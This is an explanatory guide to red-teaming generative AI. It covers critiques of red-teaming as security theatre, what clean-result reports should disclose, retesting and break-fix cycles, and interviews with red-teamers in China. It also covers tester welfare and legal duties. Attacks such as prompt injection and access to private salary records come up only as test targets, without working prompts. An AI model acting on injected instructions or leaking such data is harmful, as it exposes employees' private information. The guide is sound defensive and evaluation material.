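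This is one practitioner's report. It omits the company, the model, the prompts and any counts, so nobody outside can check how often the model failed or exactly what the experts had approved. GDELT uses the story to argue that companies should rely more on people who apply models to real material, a group that includes GDELT. The testers were experienced users of such models, so the case isn't evidence of what a beginner would find. But the mistake is plausible, and repeating the same narrow prompts more times would not have corrected it. The experts' conclusion was also too strong for any clean test to support, since no finite number of trials can show that something will never happen.

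### Red-teaming as security theatre

A company can use a clean result to reassure people even when the test was weak. *Security theatre* means measures that make people feel safer without doing much to protect them. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and colleagues argue that red-teaming comes close to this when companies or officials define it loosely and offer it as an answer to every worry about AI safety.

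The evidence comes from six red-teaming exercises and a survey of 104 research papers. The exercises covered Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the various models at DEF CON's 2023 event. Their goals ranged from finding specific national security threats to finding "harmful" behaviour in general. Even when the goal was broad, testers did not always search widely. Crowdworkers and visitors to live events had little time, typically 30 to 50 minutes per task, and some kept returning to subjects where they could easily get a bad answer, so harder subjects may have gone untested.

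All six exercises found problems, but none led the developer to withhold the model. Only half led to published examples of the harmful behaviour. Developers often gave few details of their repairs, and there was no standard way to report whether the repairs had worked. Feffer and colleagues fear that red-teaming could become "an approval-stamping process", in which a company mentions that it did the exercise but leaves out what it found or fixed. They add that a company's own staff may be reluctant to recommend blocking a release, while outsiders who would recommend it often have no power to do so.

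The papers were just as varied. Researchers used "red-teaming" for people typing prompts by hand, for software that searched for weaknesses automatically, and for attacks on a model's training. Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with harms whose definition people dispute, such as hate speech, and 19 dealt only with harms that almost everyone recognises, such as leaking private information.

This is good evidence that the label guarantees very little, but weaker evidence that the exercises were only for show. Feffer and colleagues chose their six cases from public reports, all about work done by 2023, and acknowledge that companies may do more in private. No developer withheld a model, but the developers may have repaired the faults well enough to justify release. The published reports often gave outsiders no way to check. Feffer and colleagues also concede that in every case red-teaming revealed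 harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

Later work extends this criticism. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) points out that companies are free to choose which threats to test, so they can answer almost any public concern by saying that red-teaming is under way. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that current efforts focus too narrowly on flaws in models.

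### Discovering failures and certifying safety

Defenders of red-teaming can reply that critics fault it for not certifying safety when its purpose is to discover failures. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who wrote partly in response to scepticism about red-teaming, value it for finding new kinds of harm, which a benchmark may then measure. They also say that the work of securing AI systems will never be complete, so they do not treat a test that finds nothing as proof of safety.

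Feffer and colleagues cite an older version of this argument from Wood and Duggan, who wrote that red-teaming "is not an audit" and warned that treating it as one can make people share less about possible vulnerabilities. A product team that expects a pass or a fail has less reason to tell testers which part of the product it is worried about.

The reply is right that red-teaming is best at finding failures. One confirmed leak is useful to the people who can fix it, even if the prompt that caused it was unrepresentative. But if the aim is to find failures, an exercise that finds none has produced very little, and readers can't tell whether the product was sound or the search was poor.

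*Reality Check* (2025) says that red-teaming can serve to verify that existing safeguards work, as well as to find failures, and people do rely on clean results for that purpose. Automated red-teaming also looks much like a benchmark when software sends thousands of prompts and reports a success rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines when such rates count as measurements of a system's safety.

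The critique and the reply are compatible. A company that uses red-teaming to find and repair faults does not have to give anyone a confidence interval. But if it tells customers that testers found nothing, it is making a claim about safety and should provide the information needed to judge that claim.

### What a report must disclose

Feffer and colleagues want every report to state at least the resources used, whether the exercise met its goals, what repairs followed, and what other tests the product had. Kaur proposes a longer template for results with no failures. Together with the questions they suggest for planning a test, these cover most of what a reader needs:

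| What to disclose | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Product version, date, and safeguards in place | The result may not hold for another version |
| The failure sought, and its definition | "No problems" might refer to one narrow kind of harm |
| Testers' expertise, time, tools and access | A short search by people who could not recognise the failure gives little reassurance |
| How the team chose the prompts, and how closely they match real use | The bound applies only to similar prompts |
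| What counts as one trial, with the numbers of trials and failures | Without these, nobody can calculate a bound |
| Runs per prompt, and how many prompts are rewordings of others | Related trials provide less evidence than the total suggests |
| The upper bound on the failure rate | Zero failures is not a zero rate |
| How often the same procedure finds a known fault | A clean result means more if the method usually works |
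| Important risks the team did not test | Readers may otherwise assume that the test covered them |
| Repairs made, and other tests done | The clean result may come from a retest, or may be only part of the evidence |

Companies already have most of this information but seldom publish it. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from leading AI developers, Kaur found only one rate of harm reported with exact counts of both failures and trials.

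Even exact numbers can mislead if the unit is unclear. Anthropic reported that four of 328 prompts had led Claude 2 to give a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. It had collected five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but didn't say how many of those were harmful. The rate per response, which matters most to users, could therefore be anywhere from 0.24%, if each of the four prompts produced one harmful response, to 1.2%, if each produced five.

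A useful report of a clean result for the staff chatbot could be short: "On 12 November 2026, we asked release 4.2 of the chatbot 50 questions in English, drawn at random from last month's questions about parental leave. A payroll clerk checked the answers against the current policy and found no errors. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 6%. We did not test other languages, access to salary records, or instructions hidden in documents."

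Some failures are so rare that no practical number of trials can rule them out. Kaur recommends that report writers say so and name the other evidence they are relying on. For a salary leak, that evidence could be the chatbot's permissions. If an administrator confirms that its search and tools can't reach the salary records, the company has better reason for confidence than several thousand clean conversations would give.

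## Organising repeated testing inside an organisation

An organisation needs a routine that sets out when to test again, who repairs failures and who can hold up a release in the meantime, because an application can change after it is tested. For example, an administrator may confirm in January that the staff chatbot cannot reach salary records. If a colleague connects a new folder to the chatbot's search in March, the January check no longer covers the product people are using.

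### What starts a new round

IMDA suggests retesting on three kinds of occasion, with a different amount of work for each:

| Occasion | What to test |
|---|---|
| Scheduled review | A small, targeted part of the original test set, or more if a lot has changed |
| Feedback from users | The original tests, updated to cover subjects that users raised and the tests missed |
| Significant change to the application | The same tests as before, to see whether the change affected safety |

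Significant changes include new features, a different language model, a rewritten system prompt, new connections to other software and new data sources. A new data source can expose documents that the earlier tests didn't cover. The team also has to run a new round of tests after a serious incident, such as a leaked salary letter, to check the repair and look for the same weakness elsewhere in the product.

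A supplier may alter the model without much notice, or a new group of employees may start asking different questions. Scheduled reviews can catch the effects of such changes when nobody has reported them. Ofcom recommends a new assessment with every major development, for example before and after developers add safeguards, and again once the public is using the product.

The right interval between scheduled reviews is much less clear. IMDA advises more frequent reviews where out-of-date information could be dangerous, as with clinical guidance, but does not specify an interval. Microsoft has published how many operations its red team carries out, but Bullwinkel and colleagues do not report how long the team waits before returning to a product. Many model developers told Ofcom that they run one comprehensive round before release, while others test repeatedly during development and afterwards,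 but Ofcom does not say how often. A company that retests every three months is using its own judgement, because there is no published standard to follow.

### The break-fix cycle

Microsoft calls repeated testing and repair the *break-fix cycle*. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe it as several rounds of red-teaming and repair, continuing until the system withstands a wide range of attacks. Microsoft used it to make its Phi-3 models safer. In a post about the paper by Bullwinkel and colleagues, Microsoft adds a measurement step between red-teaming and repair.

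For the staff chatbot, a cycle might begin with the adoption-leave question, which it answered wrongly in six of 50 trials. The developers remove an old policy from the document search. The testers then ask the same question another 50 times and try new questions about adoption, in case the repair helped with only one wording.

The cycle has no natural end. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that if a model has any chance of producing an output, there is a long enough prompt that will make it do so. They therefore aim to make an attack take more effort than the attacker's gain would justify. This goal makes sense for salary data, which a thief might spend weeks trying to reach, but it is less useful for accidental failures, such as when an employee asks about leave and gets the wrong date. For those, the team has to decide how many wrong answers it can accept and judge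 how much harm each could do.

Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that a fix may introduce new risks. For example, if developers stopped a salary leak by telling the chatbot to refuse any question that mentions pay, a new mother asking about her parental pay would get no answer. Ofcom gives a more serious example, where software meant to catch content that promotes suicide may also block supportive advice on the subject.

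A repair can also fail. Ofcom cites 2023 research on ChatGPT-4 and Google's Bard by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. OpenAI and Google had reportedly strengthened their safeguards, but five months later the chatbots were producing false narratives as often as before.

Microsoft has a red team find risks and product teams repair them. This helps because the people who built a product usually know best how to change it, and the testers do not have to judge their own repairs. But the red team depends on the product teams to act on its findings, and the paper does not report how many findings they repaired or how long the repairs took.

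The two sides can still work closely together despite the separation. In cybersecurity, *purple teaming* combines the red team's attacks with the blue team's defence and applies both continually. Bullwinkel and colleagues think this approach may raise the cost of an attack more than a single round of red-teaming would.

### Keeping repaired failures as tests

A *regression test* checks that a later change has not brought back an old failure. Once the developers have fixed the answer about adoption leave, the team can add the question to a permanent set that it runs in every later round. IMDA recommends repeating the same tests after a significant change, which serves this purpose, although it does not use the term.

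Before the repair, the adoption-leave answer was wrong 12% of the time. If the repair had done nothing, the chance of 50 clean answers in a row in the retest would be only about 0.2% (0.88^50). A clean retest would therefore show that the repair had helped, but the chatbot could still give the wrong answer occasionally.

A chatbot can easily pass a regression test for one exact sentence without the underlying fault being fixed. For example, a developer could add the correct answer to the system prompt, and the chatbot might still get a differently worded question wrong. The permanent test set should therefore include several wordings of each question. It should also include some related questions that the chatbot ought to answer normally, to catch a repair that makes it refuse too much. For a leaked salary letter, the best test may be for an administrator to check which folders the chatbot's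 search can open.

Somebody also has to keep the test's expected answers up to date. If the company extends adoption leave in April, a chatbot that gives the new figure will fail a test based on the old policy. IMDA similarly warns that a very low score may come from a faulty LLM judge and not from the application. The team should read some of the failed answers before asking developers to fix anything.

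IMDA accepts that an organisation may adjust a pass mark after a test, but wants evidence and a written reason for the change, so that nobody quietly lowers the mark to get a pass. Otherwise, a manager who required 95% correct answers in January could accept 90% in July and report that the chatbot had passed both times.

### Who owns a finding and who can delay a release

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* recommends that organisations track findings, rank them by risk, fix them and check that the fixes have not caused new problems. Without these steps, it warns, red-teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise".

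A finding can easily go unfixed when responsibility for the application is split. If the staff chatbot gives the wrong leave entitlement, the personnel department may be responsible for the policy document, a developer for the search and an outside supplier for the model. Each can reasonably suspect that one of the others is at fault. The chatbot's manager could keep a single list of findings, assign each to a named person with a date, and close it only after a retest.

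A project manager with a launch date to meet has a strong reason to call a fault minor, so the power to delay a release should belong to someone without that pressure, such as a director who is not responsible for the launch. The director could judge the results against pass marks that the company set before the test. Companies sometimes hold products back. According to Ofcom, OpenAI limited the release of Voice Engine, which creates synthetic speech, after small-scale tests showed a high risk of misuse.

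Ofcom describes three situations in which outside testers are particularly useful:

- The harm is specialised or very serious, such as terrorism.
- The company is small or does not have the necessary skills.
- The company wants members of the public to take part in a more open test.

Even Microsoft's red team calls in subject experts for content it cannot judge. A small company can likewise call in a specialist when nobody on its staff could recognise the failure or trace its cause.

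### Interviews with red-teamers in China

Organisations don't always work this way. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed people in China who red-team generative AI or do closely related work. They recruited 17 people, used the first two interviews to improve their questions, and based the formal study on the other 15. Six of the 15 worked for technology companies, two for outside testing firms, two on government projects and five at universities. Their average age was 26, and more than half had been red-teaming for less than a year. The interviews lasted 46 minutes on average.

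Testing usually came late. Eleven people described testing that started after developers had built the software, and four described testing just before public release. By then, a serious finding can lead to expensive changes and a missed launch. Ren and colleagues use *organisational resistance* to mean an organisation's refusal to make the substantial changes a finding requires.

One interviewee had tested weather-prediction software for a client. The testers found they could pause the sensors connected to the AI system, and they also generated false reports of weather disasters. Managers at first thought the reports might make good publicity on social media, but later they were furious and ordered the attacks to stop. The weakness was in the system's basic structure, and the defending team could not repair it. Another interviewee said that on the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that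 the testers should let the defenders win, to avoid trouble later.

Some organisations limited testing to a list of words from the start. At a social media company that used generative AI to write comments under people's posts, testers divided a fixed list of keywords among themselves, and their discussions did not go beyond those words. An outside expert who tested a government chatbot received a list of 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat any of them. Checking for listed words is easy, but it misses harmful answers that contain none of them, such as a recommendation to take a dangerous dose of medicine.

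Ren and colleagues connect such lists with *organisational mediocrity* (they mostly spell it "mediocracy"). They mean that an organisation is willing to deal with harms but removes only the worst of them, often just enough to avoid a regulator's attention. An engineer at an online shopping company said the company did not want to be the least compliant in its industry, but would "aim to be the second least".

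The third idea, *organisational inertia*, describes red-teamers who find few problems because the organisation discourages a thorough search. One possible cause is that the same people attack and defend. Several interviewees planned attacks, carried them out and then recommended repairs. A university researcher thought that testers who know how the developers trained a model tend to look for faults in predictable places.

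A manager on another project told testers to use their imagination and avoid published attacks, assuming the engineers had already fixed those. Regression tests check whether those attacks still work.

The study did not compare combined teams with separate ones, so it does not show that combined teams find fewer failures. Microsoft's interest in purple teaming suggests that close contact between attackers and defenders can be useful. A small company may have to combine the roles, because the person who maintains the chatbot may be the only one who understands it. That person can help look for faults as long as someone else runs the retest and decides whether the product has passed.

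Few interviewees used research on users to decide what to test. When Ren and colleagues asked them whom they were trying to protect, the answers were vague, ranging from teenagers to customers of an online shop. One firm did recruit users, but it chose aggressive ones to act as attackers.

Domain specialists could not fully replace ordinary users either. For a therapy chatbot, psychologists advised on standard questionnaires that worked well in clinics, but users often found them confusing or unsatisfying when they came from an AI, so the team shortened them. The team also arranged for a counsellor to follow up when a test user showed signs of distress, which is good practice.

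Eleven of the 15 interviewees had high hopes for automated red-teaming tools but did not rely on the ones available. They complained that the tools were inaccurate, performed poorly and did not suit their needs. One person did use ChatGPT to produce variations of test material. Microsoft's red team is better placed because it built PyRIT for its own work and can adapt it. The interviews are good evidence of distrust, but they did not measure the tools' accuracy.

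A sample of fifteen people cannot show how common any of these problems are, even in China. Ren and colleagues recruited some participants through others, who may have recommended people with similar experiences. Many of the most striking stories come from one person, and the managers involved did not give their side. The keyword lists may also reflect Chinese rules on online content, so they could be less common elsewhere.

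The finding about users has some support from outside China. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 people, working in eight countries, who create or reuse red-teaming prompts, and also found that they tend to overlook the user and the setting. Nineteen concentrated on single prompts instead of longer conversations. But most of the interviewees were academics, so the study provides little evidence about pressure from managers before a launch.

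It is therefore best to treat resistance, inertia and mediocrity as possible problems and check for them. A company can ask its testers when they first saw the product, whether a finding has ever delayed a release, and whether anyone has asked users what went wrong for them.

### Protecting the testers

Most of the companies in Ren and colleagues' study offered testers no formal psychological support. One interviewee said employees had to look after their own mental health. Another said repeatedly labelling harmful material was mentally exhausting. At one company, managers gradually moved the work of reviewing AI-generated pornography from men to women, after some men said it was affecting their lives and managers came to see women as less likely to leave.

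*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) found little research on how red-teaming affects the people who do it. There is more evidence about content moderators, who review disturbing posts for online platforms. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) studied 166 moderators at an international contractor and a smaller group of American moderators, whom it compared with data labellers and technical support workers. In both groups of moderators, about 26% had symptoms suggesting post-traumatic stress disorder, and 42% to 49% had symptoms suggesting depression.

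Moderators may see hundreds or thousands of items a day, so these rates should not be applied to someone who tests a staff chatbot twice a year. More useful for a small organisation is the finding that moderators who thought their workplace cared less about their wellbeing tended to have more severe depression. Gauthier and colleagues conclude that the amount of disturbing material is only part of the risk, and recommend a supportive team as well as limits on daily exposure.

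Red-teaming may add its own strain because testers have to help create the material. A tester might spend an afternoon writing as a violent racist to see whether a chatbot will join in. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, argue that acting out such roles can leave people feeling guilty or ashamed, even though they know they are talking to software. They cite a virtual-reality experiment in which people gave electric shocks to a simulated learner. Participants showed physical signs of stress although they knew she wasn't real, and they still reacted, but less strongly, when she communicated only by text.

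Pendse and colleagues take their proposals from actors, therapists, war photographers and moderators:

- After playing a hostile role, testers talk about the experience with colleagues and do something to mark the end of it, such as switching to a different computer profile.
- Managers vary the assignments, so that nobody works only on the worst material.
- Testers limit their exposure, for example by viewing small images and turning off the sound.
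- The organisation pays experienced testers to support others, and offers confidential care that is clearly separate from the employer.
- Managers tell testers which safety improvements came from their work.

These proposals are plausible, but Pendse and colleagues did not test them on red-teamers. In one study they cite, moderators who talked to colleagues were less distressed, but those who used mental health services were not. This does not show that the services failed, because the people who used them may have been more distressed to begin with.

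Testers with personal experience of a harm need particular care. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming*, asked 20 South Korean graduates of regional universities to look for stereotypes about their own group. The recruitment notice warned that the work might involve offensive content. The researchers also screened applicants for symptoms of trauma, turned away seven on those grounds and gave them information about counselling. Participants still reported stress and negative thoughts about their group, but they also felt more capable and enjoyed protecting others.

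An employee may find it harder than a volunteer to refuse work that involves distressing material. *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025) notes that research on supporting people who do such work has concentrated on full-time moderators, and that much less is known about how to warn people who do it as small online tasks. A company should describe the material before asking anyone to take part, and let people decline without giving a reason. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that testers must be able to stop when they need to. Even testing a staff chatbot can require these precautions, for instance if a tester plays an employee who is thinking about suicide.

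### What the law requires

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires companies that deploy generative AI in certain online services, mainly social media platforms and search engines, to assess the risk that users will encounter illegal content or content harmful to children. They must include the risk from any AI features the Act covers and take proportionate steps to reduce the risks they find. These duties apply even if the company rents its model from someone else. The Act does not specifically require red-teaming, but in July 2024 Ofcom, which enforces it, said it might recommend the practice in future codes or guidance. A chatbot that only a company's own staff can use would probably fall outside these duties.

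The European Union's AI Act requires adversarial testing by developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which it classes as posing "systemic risk". A company that rents such a model for its chatbot does not normally take on this duty.

Rules for particular industries can go further than IMDA's voluntary guidelines. Singapore, for example, has separate regulatory guidelines for software that counts as a medical device. A company needs to check the rules for its own country and field, especially if its chatbot gives medical or financial advice.

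### An illustrative year for one chatbot

The following calendar is an invented example for a small company with one staff chatbot and no in-house security specialist. The occasions for testing come from IMDA and Ofcom, and the use of outside experts comes from Ofcom and Bullwinkel et al. The months are arbitrary because the guidance sets no intervals.

| Occasion | Ordinary staff | Security specialist | Domain specialists |
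|---|---|---|---|
| January: before release | Ask 200 everyday questions on four topics and record the answers | Checks logins, permissions and connected documents, and tests for prompt injection | A payroll clerk and an employment lawyer write the scoring guide and check a sample of answers |
| April: scheduled review | Repeat 40 of the questions and read reports from users | Not needed unless something has changed or looks suspicious | The payroll clerk updates the correct answers |
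| July: supplier replaces the model | Repeat all 200 questions and every regression test | Repeats the January tests for prompt injection and access to private data | The clerk and the lawyer check a new sample, including answers that staff accepted |
| September: an employee reports a wrong answer about adoption leave | Repeat the question 50 times, then retest after the repair | Helps if the fault might involve private data | The payroll clerk confirms the correct answer and judges how serious the error is |
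| November: before the chatbot can book leave | Repeat the full set and try ordinary bookings | Tests whether one employee can book or cancel another's leave | The payroll clerk explains what a wrong booking would do to someone's pay |

The chatbot's manager keeps the list of findings throughout the year, and the finance director can delay a release. Before each round, the manager tells the testers what kind of material they may see.

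The April review takes little effort, but it reliably detects only fairly common faults. If a change in March had made the chatbot get one answer in 20 wrong, 40 questions would miss the problem about 13% of the time. If it got one in 100 wrong, they would miss it about two-thirds of the time. This is reasonable for a review when nothing is known to have changed, but too weak for July, when the company has a different model.

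The specialists' work can also make later rounds cheaper. If the security specialist writes down the January access checks clearly, an employee with two test accounts can repeat the simpler ones in April. The specialist is still needed in November, because a chatbot that can change records may fail in ways that nobody had reason to test for earlier. If the November test shows that employees can cancel one another's leave, the director can hold back the booking feature and let staff keep using the chatbot for questions.
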